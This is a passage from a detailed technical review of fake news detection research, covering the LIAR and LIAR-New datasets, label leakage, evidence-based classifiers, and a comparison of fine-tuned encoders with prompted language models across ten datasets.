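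| Detector | PolitiFact: real articles flagged | PolitiFact: fakes missed | GossipCop: real articles flagged | GossipCop: fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1, prompted | 11% | 64% | 20% | 75% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0% | 60% | 45% | 13% |
| SheepDog | 31% | 2% | 93% | 4% |

(For DeBERTa on real PolitiFact articles, the published recall does not fit the published accuracy, so the table uses the value that the accuracy implies.)

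LLaMA 3.1 did lean towards "real" on both datasets, as did DeBERTa on PolitiFact. On GossipCop, DeBERTa leaned towards "fake", and SheepDog labelled nearly all the real articles as fake. SheepDog therefore cannot have used a neutral tone as a sign of truth. It may have responded to something else the test articles had in common, such as being machine-written, but this would be surprising because its training data included machine-written versions of real articles.

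### True and false text from the same machine

As more journalists use language models for drafting and editing, detectors will increasingly have to judge machine-written text that may be true or false. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that style would not help with this. People tend to write differently when they lie, and a detector can learn those differences, but a language model writes in the same style whether or not the text is true.

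To test this, they used the text generator Grover, which, much like BERT, can also be fine-tuned as a detector by adding a classification layer. In one experiment, Grover read a CNN article and answered a question about it. For example, when asked who had appealed for dialogue in a dispute over Argentina's grain taxes, it named an opponent of the president, but the president herself had made the appeal. The researchers labelled the answers true or false by hand and trained the detector to tell them apart. In another experiment, they removed "not" or "no" from some sentences in *New York Times* articles and added one of these words to others, which reversed the meaning but barely changed the style.

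| What the detector had to distinguish | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written articles from machine-written ones | 94% |
| Human-written articles from ones with a machine-written sentence at the end | 95% |
| Human answers from machine-written answers | 83% |
| True machine-written answers from false ones | 71% |
| Original articles from ones with 10 negations changed | 65% |
| Original articles from ones with 2 negations changed | 53% |

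The detector could spot a single machine-written sentence at the end of a long article, so it was sensitive to small differences in style. It did much worse at judging truth. Even the 71 per cent is inflated, because false answers tended to be longer, and on short false answers the figure fell to 62 per cent.

Two volunteers tried the question-answering task on about 100 examples. One had only the text and reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other could look things up and reached 0.84. With one person in each role, the exact numbers mean little, but the gap is consistent with the text lacking the information needed to judge it.

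Schuster and colleagues generated their true and false answers with the same model and the same instructions. But a model told to write a fabrication might leave traces of that instruction in its wording. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) tries to detect machine-written fakes from such traces, using GPT-3.5-generated versions of PolitiFact and GossipCop. This could help against people who have a model invent whole articles, but not against someone who asks a model to polish a false story they wrote themselves.

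#### Detectors that treat machine-written text as fake

A detector that can easily recognise machine-written text but not falsehood may label text fake because a machine wrote it. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) tested detectors on news written by people and by language models, and found that they tended to call machine-written text fake whether or not it was true. The paper investigates whether the detectors had learned a shortcut, and reports a remedy that narrows the gap between their performance on human-written and machine-written text.

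Such a shortcut is easy to create by accident. If all the machine-written articles in a training set are fake, machine authorship predicts the label "fake" as reliably as a Reuters source predicts "real" in ISOT. A detector trained on that set could then flag accurate reports as fake because a news agency had edited them with a language model.

*Detecting Fake News in the Era of Language Models* (Sabri, Hettiarachchi and Ranasinghe, 2025) adds machine-written fakes to the task as a separate class. It compares eight models, including older classifiers, fine-tuned transformers and prompted language models, on sorting articles into real news, fake news by people and fake news by language models. Separating the two kinds of fake is useful to anyone who wants to know where false stories come from. But all the machine-written articles in this scheme are fake, so without a fourth class for true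 ones, the task cannot show whether a detector would accept a true article written by a machine.

### Which remedies work on other data

Researchers have tested few of these remedies on data from outside the training collection. ENDEF had the most realistic test, on later posts from a working detection system, and passed by a small margin, but Zhu and colleagues did not train it on one collection and test it on another. In their study, Chew and colleagues did not test their penalty on news.

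Wu and colleagues trained and tested SheepDog separately on each dataset. They attribute its large gain on the original LUN articles, from 82.1 to 93.0, to publishers that appear only in the test data. If they are right, the gain would be good evidence that ignoring style helps with new publishers. However, they also say that they split LUN at random, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation because a random split would normally put articles from the same publisher in both the training and test data.

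Tahmasebi and colleagues trained SheepDog on PolitiFact and tested it on LUN, where its macro-F1 was 66.3, while Wu and colleagues reported 93.0 after training it on LUN itself. On neutral versions of the LUN articles, the PolitiFact-trained model scored 59.7. Some drop was to be expected, because SheepDog had only 360 PolitiFact articles to learn from and LUN includes satire and hoaxes.

Tahmasebi and colleagues' own system, AdSent, did better than SheepDog on both versions of LUN. AdSent rewrites every article in a neutral tone, both in training and in use, and classifies it with a fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1. On the restyled PolitiFact articles, it scored 85.5 to SheepDog's 81.0, although it was not trained to resist changes of publisher style. But LLaMA 3.1 is far larger than RoBERTa, and they do not report how it performs when fine-tuned on the original articles, so the improvement may come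 from the model rather than the neutral rewriting. The LUN test also lacks a plain RoBERTa trained on PolitiFact, so it cannot show whether SheepDog's training helped it on the new dataset.

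## LIAR: short political claims judged without evidence

In the datasets described so far, a classifier could often predict the label from an article's publisher or the celebrities it mentioned. LIAR's statements don't carry a publisher's style. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 statements that PolitiFact had checked, mostly from 2007 to 2016. They come from debates, interviews, campaign advertisements, tweets and Facebook posts, and average 18 words. PolitiFact's editors judged each statement separately, so no label's examples all come from one outlet. LIAR is much harder than the other datasets. The best encoders in Khan and colleagues' comparison reached 62 per cent on it, and classifiers trained on ISOT did little better than chance.

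### Six grades and a low starting point

PolitiFact's grades are "pants on fire" (for ridiculous falsehoods), "false", "barely true", "half true", "mostly true" and "true". LIAR has 1,050 "pants on fire" statements and between 2,063 and 2,638 with each of the other grades. Wang read PolitiFact's reports on 200 statements and usually agreed with the verdict (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so a reader who has the evidence can mostly follow the grading.

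A few of LIAR's labels record whether a politician changed position, rather than whether a claim is true. PolitiFact rates both, and Wang merged "full flop", "half flip" and "no flip" into "false", "half true" and "true" respectively. This probably explains why LIAR contains "statements" such as "On toll roads" and "On redistricting". If so, the label "true" on these entries only means that the politician had not changed position.

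The dataset also gives each speaker's name, job, state, party and record with PolitiFact. Wang tested classifiers with and without these details and reported the following accuracies in per cent.

| Input and model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common grade | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Text, SVM | 25.8 | 25.5 |
| Text, Bi-LSTM | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| Text, convolutional network | 26.0 | 27.0 |
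| Text and speaker's name | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| Text and speaker's record | 24.6 | 24.1 |
| Text and all details | 24.7 | 27.4 |

The best text-only model was about six points more accurate than always guessing the most common grade. Wang concludes that the extra details bring a significant improvement, but they raised accuracy on the test data by only 0.4 points, or about five statements. On the validation data, the model with the extra details did worse than the text-only model.

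### The speaker's record

A speaker's record consists of five counts, one for each grade except "true". Mitt Romney's counts, from "pants on fire" to "mostly true", are 19, 32, 34, 58 and 33. Wang warns that the counts include the statement being judged and that researchers must subtract it, but does not say whether the original experiments did so.

Without the subtraction, the record of a speaker with only one statement reveals that statement's label. If the only count is a 1 under "false", the label is "false", and if all five counts are zero, the label is "true".

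Subtracting can leak the label too. If Romney's totals are the same for all his statements, a half-true statement would have the counts 19, 32, 34, 57 and 33, and a false one would have 19, 31, 34, 58 and 33. A classifier that had learned his usual totals could identify the grade by which count was one lower. Counting only verdicts published before the statement was made would avoid both leaks.

In Wang's test, adding the record lowered accuracy by almost three points. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) cites later studies in which the record helped significantly while most other details did not. Some of that gain could come from the leak. Pelrine and colleagues also point out that PolitiFact does not choose statements at random. A politician may have a bad record because the site checked a few controversial claims and ignored many accurate,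 uncontroversial ones. New social media accounts have no record. For these reasons, Pelrine and colleagues used only the text.

### What a classifier can learn from 18 words

A sentence still contains hints about its speaker. A complaint about a health care law, for instance, suggests which politicians might have made it, and a classifier can learn how often PolitiFact rates similar statements false. Wording can also suggest where a claim came from. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded social media posts from its PolitiFact data because most had been rated fake, reducing the collection from 23,495 claims to 17,856. A sentence that sounds like a viral post is therefore more likely to be labelled false, regardless of its content.

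Some phrasing is more closely related to whether a claim is true. Wang's examples include Donald Trump's remark that gross domestic product is "never below zero" and Nancy Pelosi's promise that "everybody" would have lower rates under the health care law. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, so words like "never" and "everybody" are some evidence of falsehood, but a classifier that relied on them would be wrong whenever a sweeping claim was true.

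Politicians also repeat themselves and each other. Pelrine and colleagues found near-copies in LIAR's training and test sets, including two versions of a claim that the National Labor Relations Board had stopped Boeing from building a factory in a non-union state. Recognising previously checked claims is useful in practice, but it doesn't help a model judge new ones.

Finally, an encoder retains facts from pretraining. To fill the blank in "Providence is the capital of Rhode ___", it must have learned some American geography as well as grammar. This knowledge is spread through its weights without a source or date, and the encoder cannot look anything up. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, add that stored knowledge could strengthen a classifier's biases. A model that has learned who usually makes a certain claim can use that person's reputation even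 without the speaker's name.

*Evaluation of Fake News Detection with Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models* (2022) tested whether adding outside knowledge to language models improves detection. The best model, KnowBert, which links names and terms in the text to entries in knowledge bases, reached 28.95 per cent accuracy on LIAR's six grades, 2.59 points more than BERT-base. When the researchers restricted it to one entity, its accuracy fell to 27.31 per cent, so much of the gain seems to depend on recognising what the statement is about. The gain is small, perhaps because knowing who Pelosi is does not show whether her claim about insurance rates is right.

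### From six grades to two

Most studies, including Khan and colleagues', merge the three lower grades into "fake" and the three higher ones into "real". The table compares accuracies, in per cent, for both versions of the task. The SVM results are from *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (Hasan, Roy and Nafis, 2025), and the others are from Pelrine and colleagues.

| Model | Two labels | Six grades |
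|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 56.4 | 20.9 |
| SVM on word counts | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 64.7 | 26.5 |
| BERT | 65.0 | 28.1 |
| ConvBERT | 66.7 | 27.9 |
| DeBERTa | 63.0 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 64.9 | 28.1 |

Merging the grades more than doubles every model's accuracy, but mainly because it makes guessing easier. BERT's lead over always guessing the most common label grows only from about seven percentage points to nine.

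The merger also puts the boundary in an awkward place, between "half true" and "barely true". These neighbouring grades, which make up 477 of the 1,267 statements (38 per cent) in Pelrine and colleagues' test set, now count as opposites, while "barely true" and "pants on fire" count as the same. The finer grades contain useful information even for the two-label task. RoBERTa-large scored 64.7 per cent when Pelrine and colleagues trained it on six grades and merged its answers afterwards, compared with 63.5 per cent when they trained it on two labels.

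LIAR has six grades, but each statement gets only one, even if it combines true and false details. *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models, including GPT-5, to mark the false parts of sentences in fake news stories. None reached an F1 of 0.5, even though they could compare each story with a genuine version.

#### How close the linear baseline comes

Hasan and colleagues conclude that a simple SVM matches RoBERTa and that text-only methods have reached a ceiling. They took RoBERTa's score of 62 per cent from Khan and colleagues rather than running the model themselves. Most of the encoders that Pelrine and colleagues tested scored slightly higher than the SVM. However, with about 1,270 test statements, each score has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the encoders' advantage is uncertain.

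The ceiling that Hasan and colleagues report for six grades, a weighted F1 of 0.32, also looks unreliable. The score came from AdaBoost, whose accuracy was only 23.0 per cent. A program that always chose the most common grade would have an F1 of 0.07 if the classes were weighted by their true sizes, as is usual, but 0.34 if they were weighted by how often the program predicted them. Using the second method by mistake could explain AdaBoost's result. Other researchers have also done better on this task. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) cites a text-only accuracy of 34.5 per cent.

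In Hasan and colleagues' experiments, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 99.9 per cent on the training statements and 24.9 per cent on the test statements. It had overfitted by memorising its training examples. Hasan and colleagues call this shortcut learning, but a shortcut found throughout the dataset, like the Reuters tag in ISOT, would have worked on the test data too. LIAR's low test scores suggest that it contains no single cue as strong as those in ISOT.

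### Claims that nobody could check as worded

Pelrine and colleagues' main tests used GPT-4 without training it on LIAR's labels. They asked it to rate each statement from 0 to 100, and it scored 64.9 per cent when they counted ratings above 50 as true. Raising the threshold to 71, the best value on the validation data, increased this to 68.2 per cent. A prompt that asked directly for true or false gave 66.5 per cent with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 but only 56.0 per cent with the June version. These scores come from early versions of one model and are weak evidence about current ones.

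LIAR-New, the dataset that Pelrine and colleagues built for the study, is more useful today. It contains 1,957 PolitiFact statements, nearly all from October 2021 to November 2022, after the main cutoff of GPT-4's training data. Three people judged whether each statement contained enough context to check. They labelled 927 "possible", 581 "hard" and 449 "impossible". For example, a claim that "the senator" said the earth was flat is impossible to check without knowing which senator. The distinction is partly subjective, and for 342 statements one person chose "possible" and another "impossible" before they discussed their labels.

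RoBERTa-large was trained on the original LIAR with six grades. The table shows its macro-F1 on LIAR-New next to GPT-4's with the true-or-false prompt.

| Statements | GPT-4 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Possible to check | 73.7 | 57.3 |
| Hard to check | 68.8 | 60.9 |
| Impossible to check | 58.5 | 71.5 |
| All | 68.8 | 64.0 |

RoBERTa did best on the statements that nobody could check. Factual knowledge could hardly have helped it, so it must have used patterns in wording or subject that correlated with the labels. Pelrine and colleagues do not identify these patterns. One may be that many of the uncheckable statements describe viral pictures or videos, which PolitiFact usually rates false. For example, PolitiFact's archive lists "Video shows Elon Musk saying Oreos are 'satanic'" as "pants on fire".

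About 85 per cent of LIAR-New is false once the grades are merged, so a program that always answered "false" would beat GPT-4's accuracy of 81.2 per cent. Its macro-F1 would be only 46, so macro-F1 is the better measure here. The original LIAR is much more balanced, partly because Wang collected it earlier. *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation* (2025) found that PolitiFact's ratings were spread fairly evenly in earlier years but shifted sharply towards falsehood from 2020. A detector trained on the older ratings would have learned from a far higher share of true statements than PolitiFact now publishes.

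The two models also made different mistakes on the original LIAR. Only GPT-4 was right on 241 statements, and only RoBERTa on 174. The statements only RoBERTa got right were, on average, more similar to a statement in the training data. This supports the idea that RoBERTa benefits from repeated talking points, while GPT-4 relies more on general knowledge.

### Letting a language model search the web

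A search engine can supply facts that a short claim leaves out. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, let language models query a separate search system before judging 588 statements from LIAR-New. Search raised macro-F1 from 58.9 to 71.7 for a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and from 64.1 to 71.3 for Claude 3 Haiku. It did not help Vicuna, a smaller open model.

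DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, ran a larger test with 15 models from 2024 and early 2025. The models had to give about 6,100 claims one of PolitiFact's six grades or answer that they lacked enough information. Without search, the standard models had macro-F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3, even though they were told who had made each claim. Models trained to reason before answering did not always do better. Those that improved gained only 0.06 on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 0.03. GPT-4o gained 0.50 from web search, but 46 per cent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim, so it may have looked up the verdict in many cases.

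DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, which raised GPT-4o's score to 0.90. They conclude that the models can reach the right grade when they have good information. However, each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three results for 96 per cent of claims. Pelrine and colleagues had run a fairer test, in which they removed the final verdict from the full PolitiFact article. With two labels, GPT-4 reached a macro-F1 of 90.7, compared with 98.6 when the verdict was included. GPT-4 could therefore usually follow a fact-checker's reasoning to the conclusion, which is easier than finding the evidence and reasoning from it without help.

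Newer models probably store more facts, but old PolitiFact claims are becoming a poor test of them because their training text may include the verdicts. Researchers still use such claims to test current systems. *RoE-FND* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for evidence, generate an argument for each verdict and select the better argument using lessons from past mistakes. Its authors report better results than strong competing methods on PolitiFact and Snopes claims. To show how such a system would do on today's news, researchers would have to test it before any fact-checker had published a verdict.

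### Evidence without the claim

A classifier given evidence may not compare it with the claim. Hansen and colleagues tested this with 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes. They searched Google for each claim and kept the short text extracts from the top ten results, leaving out the site that supplied the claim. They trained classifiers on the claim, the extracts, or both. A model that reasons from evidence should do best with both, because the same evidence can support "the earth is round" and refute "the earth is flat".

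Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on the same collections in *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing*, using only two labels and averaging the results of five runs. The table gives BERT's macro-F1 in both studies.

| Input | PolitiFact, six grades (Hansen and colleagues) | Snopes, five grades (Hansen and colleagues) | PolitiFact, two labels (Liu and colleagues) | Snopes, two labels (Liu and colleagues) |
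|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.282 | 0.312 | 0.626 | 0.623 |
| Evidence only | 0.359 | 0.321 | 0.641 | 0.660 |
| Both | 0.292 | 0.313 | 0.653 | 0.671 |

In Hansen and colleagues' experiments, BERT did best when it was given only the search results, without the claim. They infer that these results contain strong hints about the label. Searching for a false claim may bring up other fact-checking sites, for instance, where words such as "hoax" would reveal the answer. A 2022 follow-up with the same main title, *Automatic Fake News Detection*, also found that models relied on features of the evidence that are typical of fake news. Inserting invented statements into truthful evidence barely changed the models' output.

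The evidence-only test does not fully exclude the claim. The extracts come from a search for the claim and often repeat it, so a model can sometimes work out the claim from them. BERT's low score with both inputs may also be due to a failure of training, so it does not prove that the claim is useless. When Hansen and colleagues gradually removed the extracts from that model's input, its score hardly changed, because the model had learned to rely on the claim and largely ignore the evidence.

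In the 2023 study, using both the claim and the evidence worked slightly better than using either alone, but only about one point better than using the evidence alone. This advantage did not carry over reliably to another dataset. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT on Snopes and tested it on PolitiFact, it scored 0.511 with the claim, 0.500 with the evidence and 0.493 with both, about the same as guessing.

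#### Training against one-sided predictions

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the problem with dual adversarial debiasing. They add two small classifiers to the detector, one that predicts the label from the claim alone and one that predicts it from the evidence alone. Training alternates between two steps. It improves the small classifiers while the detector stays fixed, then holds them fixed and adjusts the detector to minimise

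$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} - \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{claim}} - \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{evidence}}$$

Because of the minus signs, the detector's total loss falls when the small classifiers' losses rise. If the word "vaccine" in a claim is enough to predict "fake", the claim-only loss is low, and the detector can reduce its total loss by changing the word vectors so that they no longer allow this prediction. It must still predict the label correctly from the claim and evidence together. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each penalty.

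This training raised BERT's score on PolitiFact from 0.493 to 0.533 when it learned from Snopes, and its score on Snopes from 0.557 to 0.565 when it learned from PolitiFact. Scores were higher when the topics changed but the fact-checking site stayed the same, and there the PolitiFact score rose from 0.621 to 0.654. The gains are consistent, but 0.533 is still not much better than guessing. The penalty may also remove useful knowledge, since a model that has learned the earth is round can correctly label "the earth is flat" false without evidence.

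### What a sentence can settle by itself

One of LIAR's test statements is that "this state" has 60,000 fewer jobs than it had in 2008. The same sentence could be true in one state and false in another, or true in 2010 and false in 2014. A classifier that receives only the words must give the same answer each time. If $p(x)$ is the probability that a statement with wording $x$ is true, averaged over the occasions on which people might say it, the highest possible accuracy with two labels is

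$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(p(x),\, 1 - p(x))\right]$$

If the sentence about jobs were true on 60 per cent of those occasions, no text-only classifier could be right about it more than 60 per cent of the time on average, regardless of its size or number of training examples. Adding the speaker and date would remove the ambiguity, but the classifier would then need the employment figures to judge the claim.

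The limit varies by sentence. For "the earth is flat", $p(x)$ is close to zero, and a model that knows the relevant facts can judge the claim from its wording alone. The same is true of Trump's claim about gross domestic product if the model knows that the economy has sometimes shrunk. LIAR contains both kinds of statement, so the scores of around 65 per cent do not show where the limit for the whole dataset lies. A better-informed model could score higher, though it would still lack facts about events after its training.

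A detector can also leave a statement unclassified. When Pelrine and colleagues allowed GPT-4 to answer that it was uncertain or lacked context, it gave no verdict on 914 of the 1,267 test statements in LIAR and classified about 82 per cent of the rest correctly. Unless its developers add this option, a fine-tuned encoder with two labels assigns one of them to every statement, even a fragment such as "On toll roads".

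## Ten datasets and twelve methods: fine-tuned encoders against prompted language models

On LIAR, prompted GPT-4 scored about the same as fine-tuned encoders. In *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) ran twelve methods on ten English datasets to find out whether this holds elsewhere. They also varied how closely the training data resembled the test data, and the ranking of the methods depended mostly on that similarity.

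### Datasets, methods and test designs

Logistic regression, an SVM and Naive Bayes are linear or nearly linear methods that use TF-IDF word counts. A convolutional network and a Bi-LSTM start from ready-made word vectors, and another network follows FakeBERT's design. BERT and DeBERTa are the fine-tuned encoders. MERMAID was built to work on unfamiliar datasets. The last three are prompted language models that anyone can download: Llama 3 (8 billion weights), Qwen3 (32 billion) and Zephyr (7 billion).

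Dell'Oglio and colleagues asked the prompted models for a one-word verdict, giving them either no examples or three examples each of real and fake news. They tried three wordings of the prompt and kept the one that performed best on validation data for the most datasets. They switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning, and no model could search for evidence.

There were four test designs:

- Train on 60 per cent of a dataset and test on 20 per cent of it, using the rest to choose settings.
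- Train on one whole dataset and test on each of the other nine.
- Train on a mixture of 2,000 texts, 200 from each dataset, and test on the remaining texts of each.
- Train on nine datasets and test on the tenth.

The paper's scores are labelled F1, but they match the accuracies calculated from its per-class results, not the macro-F1. A method that labels every report in the Syrian war dataset "real" therefore scores 0.53, although its macro-F1 would be 0.35. The table gives the scores for training and testing on the same dataset, alongside the score from always choosing the larger class.

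| Dataset | Texts | Number | Larger class | Logistic regression | BERT | DeBERTa | Qwen3, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | gossip articles | 500 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| CIDII | articles and posts on Islamic issues | 722 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| FakeVsSatire | political articles | 486 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Fakes | articles on the Syrian war | 804 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
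| Horne | political articles | 326 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Infodemic | COVID-19 posts from the Constraint contest | 10,557 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| ISOT | news articles | 44,271 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| LIAR-PLUS | short political claims | 12,784 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| NDF | articles and posts on the Notre-Dame fire | 554 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
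| PolitiFact | political articles | 504 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

### Training and testing on the same dataset

DeBERTa had the highest average score, 0.039 above second-placed BERT. Logistic regression was only 0.075 below DeBERTa on average and beat all three prompted models. It matched DeBERTa on CIDII and came within a point of it on ISOT and the Notre-Dame data, so word choice alone is enough to predict nearly all the labels in those datasets.

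DeBERTa's largest leads over logistic regression, 0.22 on Celebrity and 0.19 on Horne, come from test sets of 100 and 66 articles. The lead on Horne amounts to about a dozen articles. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues repeated the training with five random starting points, DeBERTa averaged 0.89 on Horne instead of 0.95. A statistical test on the methods' rankings found no significant difference between DeBERTa and logistic regression, though with only ten datasets such a test can easily miss a real difference.

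No method scored above 0.56 on the Syrian war reports, and both encoders did worse than always answering "real". The fabricated reports in this dataset name real places, cite official-sounding sources and keep a neutral tone. For example, one false report that Daesh had executed at least 128 civilians in Al-Qaryatayn has no sign of fabrication in its wording, and DeBERTa labelled it as real.

DeBERTa also made some errors with very high confidence. It gave a probability above 0.99 that an official tweet announcing the WHO's COVID-19 Law Lab was fake. It did the same for a post that began "So horrible to watch the massive fire at Notre Dame", which expresses a feeling and can hardly be false. Dell'Oglio and colleagues suspect that hashtags, large numbers and emotional language led the model to label posts as fake. They based this on a handful of examples and did not test it by changing those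 features.

#### The FakeBERT-style network

The network with FakeBERT's design did far worse than plain BERT and averaged 0.194 below DeBERTa. On CIDII, FakeVsSatire and the Syrian war reports, it put every test item in the same class. But it reached 0.99 on ISOT, close to the 0.98 that the FakeBERT paper reported on a Kaggle dataset.

The two networks probably differed in more than the convolutional layers, so this is weaker evidence against adding such layers to BERT than it looks. Dell'Oglio and colleagues list their convolutional network among the methods trained from scratch on BERT's vectors, and it took 13 minutes to train on ISOT, compared with more than four hours for BERT. This suggests that they froze the encoder. If so, the comparison mainly shows how much worse a network does without fine-tuning, and it leaves open what FakeBERT's extra layers add to a fine-tuned encoder. The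 researchers also say that they probably didn't search enough for good settings for this group of networks.

### Testing on other datasets

The table shows each method's median score in the four designs.

| Method | Same dataset | Trained on one other dataset | Trained on the mixture | Trained on the nine others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.765 | 0.520 | 0.710 | – |
| FakeBERT-style network | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.500 |
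| BERT | 0.805 | 0.510 | 0.770 | – |
| DeBERTa | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.850 | 0.600 |
| MERMAID | – | – | 0.670 | 0.645 |
| Llama 3, no examples | 0.740 | 0.745 | 0.660 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3, no examples | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.750 | 0.770 |
| Zephyr, no examples | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.620 | 0.615 |

(The preprint prints the same ten scores for BERT and logistic regression in the last design. At least one row must be wrong, so the table omits both.)

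When trained on one dataset and tested on another, every trained method's median score fell to between 0.50 and 0.54, below the 0.57 from always choosing the larger class. BERT's median was no better than logistic regression's, although the encoders' scores varied more and were clearly higher for some pairs of datasets.

The size of the training set did not determine which pairs worked. DeBERTa trained on the 500 gossip articles averaged 0.68 on the other datasets with broad subject matter and 0.54 on those about one event or subject. Trained on ISOT, which has almost 90 times as many articles, it averaged 0.47 and 0.46. Learning to recognise Reuters articles is of little help on other datasets, however many training examples there are.

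Dell'Oglio and colleagues also conclude that classifiers trained on full articles transfer better to short texts than the other way round, but their averages for the encoders do not support this. BERT averages 0.51 in both directions, while DeBERTa averages 0.53 from articles to datasets of short or mixed texts and 0.55 in the opposite direction.

#### What 200 familiar examples add

Training on nine datasets, with 27,000 to 71,000 texts in total, raised DeBERTa's median on the tenth only to 0.600. Training on the mixture of 2,000 texts gave a median of 0.850, almost as high as training on the test dataset itself. The mixture included 200 texts from the test dataset, and these evidently mattered more than tens of thousands of texts from other datasets.

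A few hundred labelled examples of the material a newsroom or platform receives may be more useful to it than any public dataset. But DeBERTa may also have learned each dataset's spurious cues from the 200 examples, as its score of 0.98 on ISOT suggests.

#### MERMAID and its experts

MERMAID tries to improve transfer with a mixture of experts. It uses DeBERTa to turn a text $x$ into vectors, which go to several smaller networks, the experts. Another small network, the gate, decides how much each expert should count. In general form, such a system calculates

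$$\hat{y} = \sum_k g_k(x)\, f_k(x)$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the verdict of expert $k$ and the gate's weights $g_k(x)$ add up to one. The idea is that experts specialise in different kinds of news, and a new text goes to those that know the most similar material. Some earlier systems needed a label saying which domain a text came from. MERMAID's gate uses the content alone, so the system can also classify texts from a domain that was not in its training data.

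When trained on the other nine datasets, MERMAID beat DeBERTa on eight of the ten held-out datasets. It scored 0.81 to DeBERTa's 0.67 on PolitiFact and 0.66 to 0.47 on the Notre-Dame data. But it labelled nearly all the COVID-19 posts fake and scored 0.48 on them. Its median of 0.645 is the highest of any trained method in this design but far below Qwen3's.

With only the 2,000-text mixture, MERMAID did worse than plain DeBERTa on every dataset. Dell'Oglio and colleagues blame a collapse of the gate, which sent most texts to the same expert. As evidence, they report the standard deviation of the experts' total weights divided by their mean. This ratio is zero when all experts have equal total weight and, with ten experts, reaches its maximum of 3 when one expert gets all the weight.

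The value was close to 3 for several single datasets, but that alone does not prove a collapse, because a gate that worked perfectly might also send all gossip articles to a gossip expert. A test set with equal portions of all ten datasets provides better evidence, since a working gate should spread its texts across the experts. The value on that set was still 2.42.

When the number of training texts per dataset rose from 200 to 400, MERMAID's score rose from 0.47 to 0.68 on Celebrity and from 0.52 to 0.82 on CIDII, but fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on ISOT. Apparently, 400 texts per dataset were still too few for stable results.

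### How to read the prompted models' steady scores

Qwen3's median stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 in all four designs. This steadiness is expected because the model receives no examples, so training on the wrong data cannot harm it and only the test texts change between designs. Its score is more informative, since Qwen3 reached about 0.77 on datasets for which nobody had trained it, while DeBERTa scored 0.535 in the comparable position.

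Giving the models six examples more closely resembles training. Examples from the same dataset as the test sometimes helped a great deal, raising Llama 3's score on ISOT from 0.73 to 0.88. Examples from a different dataset made little difference on average or did harm. Llama 3's median score was 0.75 with examples from the same dataset and 0.705 with examples from another.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues then chose the six most similar training examples from the mixture for each text. Zephyr improved from 0.59 to 0.75 on ISOT and from 0.81 to 0.92 on the Notre-Dame data. Llama 3 improved on some datasets but fell from 0.72 to 0.60 on PolitiFact. Similar examples therefore do not reliably improve results, and they again require labelled texts close to the ones that need checking.

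On the Notre-Dame data, Qwen3 prompted with six examples scored 0.92, the same as DeBERTa's average over five runs. Qwen3 appeared better only because its score was compared with that of one weak DeBERTa run, which scored 0.87.

#### Whether the models had seen the answers

As with old PolitiFact claims, the prompted models' pretraining data may have included the test texts or their labels. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for this, but argue that the effect is probably limited because the models did worse when prompted with examples from other datasets. This argument is weak because misleading examples could distract a model even if it had memorized the article.

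The ISOT scores are better evidence that the models had not memorised the labels. The dataset is popular and has been public for years, so memorisation should have produced far higher scores, but Qwen3 identified only about half of its fake articles.

Hindsight is harder to rule out, because a model from 2025 has been trained on years of reporting about which COVID-19 remedies failed and what caused the damage in Paris. It can therefore reject a rumour from 2020 that would have been hard to judge at the time. BERT's pretraining ended before the pandemic. The prompted models' lead on unfamiliar datasets may come from both an ability to handle new material and training on later reporting about old stories, but only the ability would help on the day a story breaks. To separate the two, Dell'Oglio and colleagues recommend testing on texts published after a model's pretraining data ends.

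### Opposite biases

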